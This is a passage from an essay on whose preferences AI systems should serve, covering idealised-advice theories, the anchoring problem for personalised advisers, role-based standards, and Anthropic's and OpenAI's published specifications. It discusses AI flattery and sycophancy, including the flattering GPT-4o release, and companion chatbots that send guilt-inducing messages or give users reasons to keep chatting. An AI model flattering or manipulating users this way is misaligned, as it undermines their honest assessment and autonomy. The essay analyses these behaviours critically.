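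Peter Railton's 1986 version handles this better. He asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual, less informed person to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill longs for a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want clear fluids. In the same way, a fully informed Omar might still feel the craving but wish that his actual self didn't.

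Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A follows his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is for box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that people's wishes would then agree.

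He also described three ways a prediction of someone's volition can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred might want either of two things. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred will complain whether or not he gets a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. Fred would accept the point about box B immediately, but he might need years of education to follow a conclusion about how to design an AI, and some conclusions might never make sense to him.

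David Sobel argued in 1994 that it may be impossible for one person to be fully informed. To compare different lives fairly, an ideal adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But not knowing about the alternatives is part of what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known another way of life. The adviser can't experience that while remembering the other lives, and if she forgets them, she can't make the comparison. Her verdict might also depend on which life she sampled first.

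Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that anyone who could absorb so much information would have changed a great deal. Such a person's reactions may have no more authority over the original person's life than a stranger's. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith extends the objection by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who recommends a future that the present Carlsmith finds incomprehensible. The enlarged version might be seeing something precious, or might have lost touch with everything the present Carlsmith cares about.

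Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists. If full information includes reading it, an altruist's ideal self is an egoist, and we need some way to decide whether the book enlightened or brainwashed her. She can't settle this by consulting her ideal self, because someone must first decide whether that self has read the book. Carlsmith concludes that imagined selves have only as much authority as we choose to give them, so we have to take responsibility for what we value.

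These are strong objections to defining a person's good as whatever an ideal self would want, but they matter less when only one relevant fact is missing. A rater who mistook flattery for an honest assessment of her business plan only needs someone to tell her about the plan's flaw before the developer asks her again.

Yudkowsky warned that in everyday life, people helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thought different precautions would apply to a vastly more capable AI, but the rule fits developers of present-day chatbots well, since they can usually tell people the fact they are missing and ask what they want.

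He also thought that predictions about distant future selves should serve more as warnings than as instructions. By the same reasoning, a developer who merely suspects that Nora would object to guilt-inducing messages has enough reason to stop sending them. The developer would need much better evidence to justify steering her towards a new career.

### Which self should an adviser follow?

Even without idealising anyone, a developer may have to choose whether to serve a user as she was when she started using a product or as she is now. Lang (2025) calls this the anchoring problem in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, which discusses personalised AI advisers that would help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she hopes to be, and give advice that helps her become more like that person.

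But people's hopes change. Suppose that in January Nora asks an adviser to help her spend less time with her chatbot and make some friends, and by June she says she is happy as she is. An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps working towards her January goal, while one that "chases the horizon" switches to what she wants in June.

If an adviser always held someone to her original goal, it would bind her to a goal she may have outgrown, perhaps because she met people and found that she preferred a quiet life. Always following her latest wishes would treat every lapse as a change of heart. It would also leave her vulnerable to anyone who could influence what she wants, including the adviser.

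People face a similar problem when they care for someone with dementia. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) notes that we usually consult a person's values when choosing on their behalf, but that dementia can weaken their attachment to things that used to matter to them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1993 that the earlier values should prevail, because the person held them when she could still judge her life as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska replied in 1999 that many patients can still value things when they can no longer plan how to pursue them. If she is right, losing some abilities doesn't automatically give a person's earlier values authority over her current ones. Nora has lost none of those abilities, so there is even less reason to let her January preferences override her June ones without asking her.

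Lang proposes that the adviser reason with Nora instead of silently choosing one of her selves. It would remind her what she said in January, point out that she has since turned down four invitations, and ask whether she has changed her mind or given up. It should accept a new goal but ask for a good explanation if the change is sudden and radical. Lang thinks this gives the adviser more authority than a flatterer has, but less than someone who decides for her.

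The proposal is sensible and would produce better evidence than a star rating, because Nora's reasons would be on record. But a persuasive adviser could steer her to a particular conclusion while appearing only to ask questions. The risk is greatest if the adviser and the companion chatbot are the same product, since its developer benefits when she decides to stay. She would be safer reviewing the goal with a friend, or with a system whose developer gains nothing from her answer.

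### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should stop treating anyone's preferences as the ultimate target. Preferences change and depend on context, and people construct them from reasons and values that a single score leaves out. They propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

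On this view, a developer would ask raters which answer about the business plan a good adviser would give, rather than which one they like. Someone may enjoy the flattering answer more and still agree that an adviser ought to mention a serious flaw. If 70 of 100 raters say they like the flattering answer and 80 say a good adviser would give the frank one, the results don't conflict, because only the second question is about the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize current methods for treating judgments about a particular norm as if they were people's overall preferences.

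They still see a place for learning scores from choices in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Unlike advising someone whether to leave her job, choosing the more readable of two translations may be such a task.

Li gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on a patient's care as a whole and doctors on diagnosis and treatment. If a developer pools their ratings, the result may suit neither job, even though both professions accept the same basic principles of medical ethics. Li also notes that negotiating standards puts a burden on the people who have to take part. Groups with less time and fewer institutions to organise them may have less say, which would make existing inequalities worse.

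A defender of preferences could add that people still bring their preferences to a negotiation, and some have more power than others. If companion-chatbot companies helped negotiate the standard for their products, it might well permit messages that keep people talking. Kanwal and Tran make a related criticism of alignment research in general, that it focuses on which values a system should follow and neglects how the system changes people's values over time.

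Lang's case for personalised advisers raises another difficulty. Generic advice about the value of careers in law and botany leaves out what matters to the person choosing between them. A good role standard would therefore have to tell the assistant to help people according to their own values, which brings back the anchoring problem. The standard can still rule out some answers to that problem. For example, it might forbid a companion chatbot to discourage Nora from seeing friends, whichever version of her the developer decides to follow.

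### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Two leading developers have published standards of this kind. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI revises its Model Spec from time to time.

Anthropic's constitution accepts forms of reliance on Claude that the user would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, for example, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve her skills. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is valuable and not because they feel compelled.

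OpenAI's Model Spec tells its assistant not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting people's ties to the wider world, which discourages behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance, even when someone sees the assistant as a companion. The spec also forbids the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself, which should rule out prolonging a conversation to sell a subscription.

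These statements describe how the systems should behave but don't specify which human choices the developers trained them on. Anthropic has said that Claude uses the constitution to generate and rank training examples. OpenAI has described the Model Spec as guidance for the researchers and contractors who produce training data. Neither company has published the human feedback used to train its current models, so outsiders can't tell whether a five-star rating from someone in Nora's position counts as much as anyone else's.

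A written standard doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it either. The Model Spec warned against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Developers could give outsiders more evidence by publishing tests of their reward models. In one such test, a user says at six in the evening that she wants to be asleep by eleven, but at eleven she is still chatting. The reward model then scores two replies, one wishing her good night and the other giving her a reason to stay.
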